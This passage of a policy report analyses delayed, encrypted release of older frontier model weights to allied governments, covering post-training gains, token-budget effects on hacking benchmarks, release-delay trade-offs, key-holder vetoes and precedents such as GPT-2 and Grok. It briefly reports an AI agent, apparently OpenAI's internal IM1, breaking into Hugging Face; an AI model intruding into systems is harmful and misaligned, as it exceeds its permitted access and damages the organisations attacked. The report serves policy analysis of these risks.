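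The harms most likely to last are attacks on equipment that nobody updates, biological attacks for which no country has prepared, and a government's surveillance of its own citizens. Surveillance was one of Banerjee's exceptions to the view that stolen weights lose their value quickly, and it is the hardest of the three to defend against. A model that can read a country's private messages and pick out the government's critics will still be able to do so in ten years. Encryption may protect some of those messages, but the critics can't change what runs on the government's computers. The marginal risk of release does fall with time, as similar models become free to download.

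## Can old weights be improved after release?

A recipient can improve an old model by training its weights further, letting it compute for longer on each answer, or connecting it to better tools. Depreciation does not account for these improvements, because it compares a fixed set of weights with a moving frontier. Any improvement helps a recipient that wants a useful fallback, but it may worry a supplier that agreed to the release because the model was out of date.

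### Two months of post-training

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, is a useful test because it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai states that "every gain comes from post-training". The table combines Z.ai's own scores with those in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. GLM-5.2 (max)*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
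| Long tasks at a computer's command line | 4.6% | 28.3% | Z.ai |
| Software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% | Z.ai |
| Exploit tasks solved out of 869, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 | Z.ai |
| Workflows in business software | 28% | 62% | Artificial Analysis |
| Scientific programming | 51% | 59% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% | Z.ai |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 41% | 42% | Artificial Analysis |
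| Physics reasoning | 21% | 19% | Artificial Analysis |

GLM-5.3 is much better than GLM-5.2 at long tasks but barely better at answering from memory. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose almost eight points with tools and one point without them. The small gain without tools may reflect the limits of an old base model, but Z.ai also focused the extra training on coding, so the model had less practice in the areas where it barely improved.

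The overall gain equalled perhaps three or four months of frontier progress. In August, Artificial Analysis rated GLM-5.3 level with Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, although Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters. On Epoch AI's index, closed models first passed GLM-5.2's score in November 2025 and Kimi K3's in March 2026. This estimate assumes the two indices would rank the models the same way. The gain was larger in exploit writing, since it brought GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview.

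Z.ai relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The developer builds many "environments", each with a task and an automatic check, such as a broken program and tests that a correct repair would pass. The model attempts each task repeatedly, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as saying it designed the new tasks to look like "real units of expert work". The Interconnects newsletter post *GLM-5.3* argues that distillation was not the main cause of the gains, because a developer can copy a stronger model's answers but not the environments used to train it or the systems that run them.

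Z.ai knew how it had built the base, but a recipient of someone else's weights would not. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, is closer to a recipient's position. It took Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code-heavy data, and then ran reinforcement learning in an imitation of its own editor. The result, Composer 2, scored 61.7 per cent on a command-line test, up from 47.9 for Cursor's previous model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. That comparison does not show how much Cursor improved Kimi K2.5. But two months later Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi weights, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it came third in a ranking of coding agents. An outside company can evidently build a competitive product on weights it did not train.

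### Is improvement cheap?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an influential early estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques for improving finished models and expressed the benefit of each as a "compute-equivalent gain". The gain is *C*′/*C*, where *C* is the amount of computing used to train the model and *C*′ is the amount an unimproved model would need to match its score after the improvement.

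For example, researchers taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. This took about 0.1 per cent of the computing used for its original training. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much computing to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than 20 times the training computing. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original. They estimate that the computing for GPT-4's training cost about $50 million, so the extra training would typically cost under $500,000.

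Davidson and colleagues calculated these gains from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains applied only to a narrow kind of task, so a fivefold gain in arithmetic does not make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the computing power.

Since then, the most effective post-training has come to require much more computing. Cursor's own training accounted for 85 per cent of the computing behind Composer 2.5, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). If that total includes Moonshot's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much computing as Moonshot had. The work is also difficult. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding model, identifies training infrastructure rather than model size as the main bottleneck. About 16 per cent of the feedback that model received in training was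 wrong, and its developers had to rebuild the system in which it practised to get the error rate below 2 per cent.

A small group can still add a search tool or a better prompt for very little money. But improvements like those in Composer 2.5 require an organisation with a large budget and experienced engineers. As a result, far fewer recipients could make them than the 2023 figures suggest.

### More computation and better tools

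A recipient can also improve results without changing the weights by letting the model use more tokens. The model can then try more approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes. This only requires more time on the chips.

In 2026, the AI safety organisation Lyptus Research measured how hacking ability changes when a model can use more tokens. It used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped estimate how long each would take a human expert (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

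Lyptus found that the length of task the best models could manage had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The larger budget multiplied GPT-5.3 Codex's task length by 3.4, which is 1.76 doublings, so five times the tokens was worth

1.76 × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress. Because those trends come from tests with a limited budget, they understate what a determined attacker could do with any given model.

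Older models benefit less from larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that when AISI and Irregular gave several models much larger budgets than usual, those released in November 2025 gained more than their predecessors. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and an average attempt at fifty million tokens cost only about $10. This steady gain may not hold outside hacking, and METR's results suggest that it does not hold for all software tasks. Even in hacking, extra time is sometimes a poor substitute for training. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 29 exploit tasks with two hours per task and 39 with six hours, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 with two hours.

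Extra computation does little for an old model's value relative to newer models, because a newer model can use the same computation at least as well. But it still raises the old model's absolute capability, which is what matters for misuse.

Better tools have a similar effect. Engineers surround a model with software, often called a scaffold or harness, that stores notes, runs programs and divides a large job among several copies of the model. Davidson and colleagues found one such system that improved coding as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, though it cost about eighty times as much to run. Giving the model more information can also help. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4.1 had to trigger known software flaws. The model succeeded 3 per cent of the time with the least information about the flaw and 17 per cent with the most. Someone who had studied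 a target for months could give an old model the same kind of help.

Tools also keep improving after the weights are released. A recipient could connect a 2026 model to a 2029 debugger or medical database, if the model was capable enough to use it. This could be one of the most valuable improvements for a government using the model as a fallback, since up-to-date documents would supply some of the information missing from the model's training data.

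### What a rival can learn from the file

Running a model requires knowing how its parts fit together, so releasing the weights also reveals the architecture. The published files of GLM-5.2 show that it has 78 layers, most of which contain 256 specialised sub-networks, and that it uses eight of them for each fragment of text, plus one that is always active. They also show that Z.ai adopted a technique from DeepSeek, another open developer, that reduces the computation needed to process long texts by comparing each fragment with only some of the earlier ones. Other developers can now learn from Z.ai's design.

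The weight files do not include the training data or the recipe. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai began training that model's base on 27 trillion tokens, with code and reasoning early on. A recipient with only the weights could not reconstruct that process, but might not need to, because it would already have the model it produced.

The base model is probably worth more to a rival than the architecture, especially if the supplier's newest model is built on the same base. If Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 and kept GLM-5.3 secret, its rivals would have had the base of its best model and lacked only about two months of post-training.

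Released weights also make distillation easier. A rival that distils a hosted model has to send millions of requests, which the provider can limit or block. Someone with the weights could generate any number of unfiltered answers on any subject, and could also see the probability the model gave to each possible next token, which is more informative than the text alone. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters may explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks. If Moonshot did train it on Claude's answers, the filters would have kept most advanced attacks out of them. This is only a hypothesis, and GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can build up hacking skill through its own post-training.

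How much releasing old weights shortens the supplier's lead depends on the rival. A developer that already has a better model might gain almost nothing beyond a few design details and perhaps some lessons from areas where the released model was unusually strong. A state whose own best model was three years behind would then be one year behind, and could become a new competitor.

### What holds a recipient back

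That new competitor would still need chips. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing because the model has to attempt each task many times. Z.ai reports that it more than doubled the speed of this process by improving its software, but a less experienced team might struggle to do the same. A recipient could also rent computing instead of owning chips. In its statement about Composer 2, Moonshot said that Cursor used a reinforcement learning service hosted by another company, Fireworks AI (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The recipient would then depend on a provider while improving the model, but not while running the finished version on its own chips.

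Suitable data may now be easier to get. Interconnects describes a growing trade in training environments, including sales by American companies to Chinese developers. Skill is harder to buy, and Interconnects credits much of GLM-5.3's success to the quality of Z.ai's staff and its close ties to Tsinghua University. AI may eventually do more of the post-training work. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well a model can post-train another model, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, compared with 31.7 for GLM-5.2.

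The base model also limits how much post-training can improve old weights. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor found the better its base model was at predicting text, the better the final model performed after reinforcement learning. An old base therefore tends to produce a weaker result than a new one given the same post-training. Cursor raised this limit by first training the base on more code, but a recipient that continued this training far enough would be doing much of the work of a frontier developer.

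### Effective age

Suppose a supplier releases a vintage when it is twelve months old, and the recipient then improves it by the equivalent of five months of frontier progress. The model now has an effective age of seven months, because it performs like a model of that age. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, its gap to the frontier would shrink from 14 points to about 8.

The five-month gain is an assumption, somewhat above GLM-5.3's estimated overall gain and probably below its gain in exploit writing. If the recipient needs three months to make the improvement, the frontier also advances by three months, so the model is 15 − 5 = 10 months behind when it is ready. It then falls behind as before unless the recipient finds further improvements.

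A model's effective age can differ by field. After these improvements, a twelve-month-old model's knowledge of physics might still be twelve months out of date. In hacking, if using five times as many tokens added ten months of progress, as it did for GPT-5.3 Codex, the model's effective age would be only two months compared with newer models on the smaller token budget.

A recipient could apply the same improvements to a free model. If the best open-weight model is five months behind the frontier, it is usually a better starting point than a closed model that is twelve months behind, so releasing the closed one adds little. The exception is a closed model with an unusually good base. Greenblatt estimated that Kimi K3's base was about eight months behind the frontier, while the finished model was about four months behind. On those figures, a six-month-old closed model could score lower than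 Kimi K3 and still have more room for improvement. That advantage would probably be gone by twelve months.

A supplier could miss this if it tested only the finished model under ordinary conditions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that tests with a limited token budget and a simple scaffold understate what models can do. It also reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack that no model had completed before. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", with precautions starting below the level of ability currently considered dangerous. Before a release, the supplier could post-train the old model on the most worrying tasks, give it a large token budget and good tools, and compare it with the best open-weight model after the same treatment.

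## How long should release be delayed?

A short release delay means the supplier gives away weights that nobody else has matched, while a long one leaves the recipient with a model worse than one it could download for free. Improving the old weights doesn't solve this, because the recipient could improve the free ones in the same way.

### Three, six or twelve months

Epoch AI puts the catch-up lag at four months in general ability and six to seven months in cyber. Subtracting the release delay from these lags gives a rough idea of how a newly decrypted vintage would compare with the best free model.

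| Release delay | General ability (4-month lag) | Cyber ability (6–7-month lag) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month ahead of free models | 3–4 months ahead |
| 6 months | 2 months behind | level, or up to 1 month ahead |
| 12 months | 8 months behind | 5–6 months behind |

At its recent pace of 14 index points a year, the frontier advances about 9 points in eight months. Epoch AI compares an 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the recipient would get a clearly inferior model under a twelve-month delay.

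The delay has to be less than four months for the recipient to get something better than a free model, but about seven months for the supplier to avoid adding to what hackers can already download. No delay meets both conditions, and a compromise may be worse than meeting only one. At six months, the recipient gets a weaker general model than it could download, and the supplier may still be giving hackers something new.

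Fable 5, for example, was released on 9 June 2026. With a three-month delay, its weights would have come out on 9 September, when the best free models still trailed it. With a six-month delay, they would come out on 9 December, five weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher general score than Fable 5. But that score doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro can write exploits as well as Anthropic's best models.

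The size of the conflict depends on whose measurement of the lag is used. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 had a general lag of about six months and a cyber lag of about four, the reverse of Epoch AI's order. A five-month delay would therefore have suited both sides. But a supplier that trusted AISI's simulated network attacks, which gave a longer cyber lag, would have insisted on seven months.

A recipient that refuses to run Chinese models could accept a somewhat longer delay. In early December the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the frontier, so a five-month-old American vintage would be an improvement. A supplier concerned only about general ability could agree to a five-month delay, but one concerned about hacking would still want seven months, which would leave the vintage about a month behind the free American model.

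### A fallback that keeps ageing

Depreciation makes release safer for the supplier, but it also weakens the recipient's protection against a cutoff. Under a six-month delay, the recipient's newest usable vintage is six months old on the day the supplier ends hosted access. If the supplier delivers each vintage only when its release is due, deliveries stop that day too, and a year later the recipient's newest vintage is eighteen months old.

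It helps if the supplier has placed locked copies in the recipient's data centres in advance. The recipient then has six months' worth of vintages that it can't yet open. If the key holders keep to the schedule, these unlock one after another, and the recipient's newest usable model remains six months old for another six months before the stock runs out. With a release delay of *D* months, the age of the newest usable vintage *t* months after a cutoff is

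- *D* + *t* without locked copies;
- the larger of *D* and *t* with them.

The table shows the ages for a six-month delay. It assumes that the supplier deployed new models steadily until the cutoff.

| Time since the cutoff | Age without locked copies | Age with locked copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 30 months | 24 months |

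If recipients hold locked copies, the length of the delay stops mattering once a cutoff has lasted longer than the delay. A year into a cutoff, a recipient with a three-month delay and one with a twelve-month delay would both be running a twelve-month-old model. A short delay therefore helps most in a short cutoff, such as the eighteen days in June 2026. In a long cutoff, it matters more whether the recipient already holds the locked copies and whether the key holders will open them.

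As long as the frontier keeps moving and new free models keep appearing, the fallback will fall behind them. If the best free model trails the frontier by four months, a twelve-month-old vintage is eight months behind that model, and a two-year-old vintage is twenty months behind. Dennis and colleagues raise the similar objection that AI benefit sharing in general may prove redundant if AI spreads through the market anyway. They note that people had already downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, in more than 150 countries.

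### What old weights are still good for

One reply is that an old model can keep doing useful work. In September 2026, Mozilla compared leading closed and open models and concluded that both could do tasks that take a person less than eight hours and neither could do tasks that take more than twelve. The closed models' four-month lead therefore mattered only for tasks of eight to twelve hours. An office whose longest task takes an afternoon might not notice the difference, but someone would have to check the results, because Mozilla counted a model as able to do a task if it succeeded half the time.

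Some users prefer weights they control even when a newer hosted model is available. According to the Interconnects newsletter post *GLM-5.3*, AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and its behaviour stayed the same. Some ran it on their own clusters to make it faster.

Having a copy of the weights can also matter when there is no diplomatic dispute. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Commey, it first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own copy of GLM-5.2, which also kept the records away from outside providers. It now recommends that defenders keep a tested model of their own for work that hosted models refuse.

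The US government wants similar protection for itself. In a memorandum from June 2026, the month of the Anthropic cutoff, the president told national-security agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing the systems that the agencies rely on for their missions.

These examples give good reasons for holding some weights, but the researchers and Hugging Face were using a free model. A sharing agreement is justified only if the supplier's old weights have some advantage over free ones.

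Older models from an ally might offer independence from a rival. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Beijing can't switch off a copy that somebody has downloaded, but a government may worry about what the developer trained into it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models come with some political discipline built into their weights. A foreign ministry might reasonably prefer to draft its briefings with an ally's older model.

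The ministry could also avoid Chinese models by downloading an American open-weight model. On the December figures, a twelve-month-old vintage would be about six months behind the best of those. Unless the vintage is unusually good at something the ministry needs, wanting to avoid Chinese models is a reason to accept a delay of up to six months, but not twelve.

### If the free models stop coming

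A promise to release old weights would be worth far more if companies stopped publishing new open-weight models. Most of the leading ones come from China, and Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop their release. So far, open models have brought China foreign users, investment for its start-ups and a way to undercut American companies. Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissent would change the policy of allowing these releases, because the state already monitors its internet closely, but he thinks the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could.

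Beijing has already begun to take more control. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television said the controls would cover the transfer of models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through APIs, websites and apps. The proposal would therefore regulate the weights but not hosted access, which the American order in June had cut off.

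Open releases have continued. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, cites an account that DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had completed the registration for open release by 22 October, and that companies could carry on with their commercial plans as usual. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks later. But officials could use the registration step to block a release.

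If free releases stopped today, the best free model would remain four months behind today's frontier, while newly decrypted vintages would keep improving. The vintages would catch up with the free model after two months under a six-month delay and after eight months under a twelve-month delay. After a year, a newly decrypted vintage would be ten months ahead of the best free model under the six-month delay and four months ahead under the twelve-month delay.

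When a vintage is ten months ahead of every free model, releasing it has a high marginal risk. This is when the recipient would most need the agreement, but also when the supplier would most regret making it. A supplier that agreed to the schedule because free models made its old weights harmless would have a strong reason to break its promise.

### Whom does withholding delay?

A longer delay can hold back defenders as well as attackers, so it isn't always safer. Commey's model of withholding has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and defenders. The defenders are spread across many organisations, and most can't steal a model or buy one through intermediaries.

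While the developer withholds its model, adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate of λₛ a year and defenders at a rate of λ_D. Each rate stays constant, so the average wait is 1/λ years. When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. If ρ is the annual discount rate, a group's expected time with a substitute, counting later years for less, is

*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

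The expected discounted time a group has with the capability rises with λ, so withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more of that time than defenders exactly when λₛ is greater than λ_D. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about thirteen and seventeen months. With a discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, out of a possible 2.86.

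Some recipients could be in the defenders' position. An ally that refuses to use Chinese weights gives up one of the quickest ways to get a substitute, while a hostile intelligence agency probably has no objection to using them. A long release delay would then hold back the ally more than the agency.

Commey also calculates how much immediate release would add to each group's abilities by a given date. If the model is worth *q* to a group, release adds

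*q*e⁻^(λ*t*)

after *t* years, because e⁻^(λ*t*) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, after one year release adds 0.50*q* for defenders and 0.39*q* for sophisticated adversaries at the baseline rates. Opportunistic adversaries, with a rate near zero, gain almost the full *q*. Handing the weights to one government would help them only if the weights leaked, so Commey's results for public release exaggerate this danger for a transfer between states.

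The comparison can also favour withholding. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would add nearly four times as much to the adversaries' abilities as to the defenders'. Even when withholding favours adversaries, release might do more harm overall, because it also helps opportunists and nobody can undo it.

The same formula shows why an average lag offers weak protection. If substitutes appeared at a constant rate and took four months on average, there would be a 22 per cent chance that none existed after six months and a 5 per cent chance after twelve.

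### A head start for selected defenders

Commey also considers giving the model to selected defenders first and releasing it publicly later. The window helps only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, the probability that they finish in time is

μ / (μ + λₛ) × (1 − e⁻^((μ + λₛ)τ)).

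Under Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5, defenders take about five months on average. The table gives the resulting probabilities for several windows.

| Length of the window | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% |
| 3 months | 42% |
| 6 months | 60% |
| 12 months | 70% |
| No limit | 72% |

Most of the benefit comes in the first six months, because by then either the defenders have finished or the adversaries have found another model, in most cases. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast, even a long window achieves little. With μ at 0.5 and λₛ at 4, a full year gives defenders an 11 per cent chance of finishing first, and a longer window would barely improve on that.

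KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for only about two weeks of security checks, and to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users at first. At Commey's baseline rates, two weeks would rarely be long enough for partners to deploy fixes. A delay of several months could do more if the supplier used it to give software maintainers hosted access and the money to act on what they found.

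Commey's inputs are illustrative and shouldn't be used to set a release date. The best window at the baseline is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows. Widening the range of inputs raises the share of cases in which permanent control is the best policy from 8 to 32 per cent. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute and how many attackers depend on public releases. Published catch-up lags don't provide these figures, since a model can exist for months before a particular group manages to use it.

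Some of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. It assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but when Moonshot publishes an AI model, both can download it on the same day. It leaves out partly adequate substitutes and leaks from the selected defenders. It also assumes that the developer always keeps to the announced policy, which is what a recipient doubts.

### One key for each vintage

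A schedule needs a separate key for each vintage, because a single key that decrypted the oldest model would also decrypt the newest. The supplier should generate each key at random. Otherwise, a recipient that had opened several vintages might work out the next key from the earlier ones. The supplier would then split each key among the holders by the threshold method. When a vintage is due for release, the holders would combine only their shares of that vintage's key.

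The recipient also needs to know that a locked file contains the promised model. It can't inspect an encrypted file, so a supplier could hand over an inferior model, or nothing usable, without anyone noticing until the cutoff. A neutral laboratory could run the model, watch the supplier encrypt it and publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The package should include the software needed to run the model, and the recipient should practice running each vintage it is allowed to open.

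The supplier will also want to test each vintage before its release date. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. It also points out that there is no common standard for such decisions, and that one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. An agreement would therefore need its own pass mark, set before anyone knows which vintage will be tested against it.

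The tests should also start early enough to finish before the release date. In July 2025, a week before the planned launch, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to do more safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research explaining the caution: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI gave no new date. The model, gpt-oss, came out less than four weeks later, but a recipient whose access had been cut off could not have known the wait would be short.

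### When does the clock start?

Under the simplest rule, the delay starts on the day the supplier first deploys a model. Everyone can see a public launch, but the supplier might keep its best model for internal use, and then the delay would never start. OpenAI's IM1, the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, was for internal use only. The agreement could count internal use as deployment, but recipients would need inspectors or whistleblowers to find out when it began.

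Another rule would release a vintage once an open-weight model matches it. This ties release to marginal risk and adjusts if the catch-up lag changes. Developers already reason similarly. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than closed frontier models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later. The article objects to holding open models back this way because it would keep the best models behind paywalls over speculative risks.

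A matching rule needs a reliable way to judge when a free model has caught up. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap, so a rule that used them could release a vintage months before a free model had really caught up. An open-weight developer could also force a rival's weights out early by training its own model to do well on the agreed tests. Private tests are harder to manipulate, but the recipient would have to trust whoever ran them. The rule would also need separate tests for cyber and biology.

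Even with perfect tests, the recipient gains little from the matching rule. The rule releases a vintage only when an equally good model is free, so the vintage is useful mainly to a government that distrusts the free model. If free releases stop, which is when the insurance would be most valuable, the rule never releases the supplier's newer models because no free model matches them.

A better rule might release a vintage when a free model matches it or when it reaches a fixed age, whichever comes first. With a limit of twelve months and a typical lag of four to seven months, matching would usually come first. If free releases ended, the recipient would still get every vintage after a year. The supplier might have to release some models that nobody else had matched, so it would probably want something in return, such as stricter security at the recipient's data centres.

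For models too dangerous to release even after the delay, the agreement could require a weaker substitute. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their models after a set lag. These are meant to let outsiders study safety, but a small version could also serve as a modest fallback that is cheaper to run. The supplier would still have to test it, since a small model can be dangerous too.

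### Who can stop a release?

A supplier will want the power to halt a release if tests find a new danger, a coup replaces the recipient's government or a war begins. Other members may want the same power, because a biological risk would threaten them too. But if the supplier can halt releases alone, the recipient is again relying on the supplier's goodwill.

The supplier is most likely to use a veto during the same dispute that leads it to end hosted access. If one government makes both decisions, the recipient can lose its service and its locked copies on the same day. It can keep running the vintages it has already decrypted, but it gets no newer ones. A year into a cutoff with a six-month delay, its newest model would be eighteen months old instead of twelve, the same as if it had never received the locked copies.

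The events of June 2026 suggest how easily and quickly a supplier could invoke a clause that let it halt a release on grounds of national security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) records that the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and judges the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. According to *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026), this was the first time a government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, and Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of going to court. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

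A safer clause would let any member request a halt to the release of one named vintage for, say, ninety days. The member would have to show that the vintage was substantially more dangerous than the best free models. The halt would expire unless a majority that included at least one recipient voted to extend it. This would give the supplier time to deal with an unexpected test result without letting it block the whole schedule. But the supplier could lose the vote, and the release would then go ahead even if the supplier considered it dangerous.

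A halt can expire under the treaty, but the treaty can't force anyone to combine their key shares. In the earlier example with five key holders, the two recipients need one more holder to decrypt the weights. If the neutral state and the international agency side with the supplier, the three can block the release even after the halt expires. The supplier could pressure both by threatening to withhold chips or future models. It could also forbid the release under its own export laws and punish companies that help the recipients run the weights. Removing the supplier's formal veto therefore reduces the risk of a cutoff but doesn't eliminate it.

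The recipient's safest asset is a model that it has already decrypted and tested on its own machines. If a twelve-month delay applies from the first model deployed after signing, the recipient would have no such model for a year. It could ask the supplier to hand over an older model on the day the agreement takes effect, before the recipient gives up any AI programme of its own.

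## Where have rules for releasing older technology been tried?

No government appears to have promised another government a series of frontier models on fixed dates. The closest precedents are AI developers' delayed releases of their own weights and American export rules that let older or weaker technology go abroad.

The table gives the launch dates of six models and the dates when their developers promised and published the weights. Three of the models come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

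| Model | Launch | Promised date for the weights | Actual date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | none fixed | November 2019 | 9 months |
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | by 18 March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | 4½ months |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | "coming months", as of February 2025 | August 2025 | 12 months |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about February 2026 | still unpublished in late 2026 | at least 21 months |
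| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | about 28 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 11 days |

### GPT-2 in four stages

GPT-2 was a text-writing model that OpenAI built in four sizes. OpenAI worried that people would misuse the larger ones, so it published the smallest in February 2019 and the others in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and apply what it learned from each version to the next. OpenAI did not commit to a final date. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, it planned the last release for a few months later but said that misuse of the third version, or a research partner's findings, could change this.

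Before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the small gain over the version already in circulation made it more inclined to release the largest. Another partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

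By then OpenAI could not have kept the ability to itself. It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Other developers published larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had also done a staged release, praised the intention but told MIT Technology Review he doubted the fanfare was warranted. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and had to start creating them. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is a good example of a supplier waiting until others had caught up and then keeping its word, but it is poor evidence about whether waiting prevents harm, because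 a model this weak might have done little harm even if OpenAI had published everything in February.

A waiting period also works only if the weights don't leak before it ends. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them after twelve days.

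### Grok 3 is late

xAI comes closest to the policy of releasing old models and keeping new ones. Musk announced on 11 March 2024 that Grok-1 would be open within a week, and it was. Grok 2 took much longer. Musk promised its weights when Grok 3 launched, and xAI published them six months later, when Grok 2 was a year old and stronger open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 had been available since January. The release therefore can't have added much risk, or given users much that they lacked.

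The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence bars people from using Grok 2 to develop or train other large models. A supplier worried about helping a rival might want the same clause in a sharing agreement, though it would be hard to enforce against a government that trains models in secret.

When the Grok 2 weights were published, Musk promised to release the Grok 3 weights in about six months. In February 2026, when the six months were up, he was asked whether xAI would make Grok 3 open and answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). In July, Reddit users complained that the weights still had not been released, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. By late 2026, xAI had moved on to Grok 4.7, but Grok-1 and Grok 2 were still the only main Grok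 models with published weights.

Musk's delay has no obvious safety explanation. By December 2026 much better models than Grok 3 were free to download, so releasing it would have added very little risk. A supplier can evidently fail to release old weights even when depreciation has removed most of the reason to keep them. Nobody outside xAI had a copy to decrypt or a contract to enforce. If recipients had held locked copies and a majority of the key holders had agreed to unlock them, they could have opened Grok 3 on the promised day.

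### Eleven days for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

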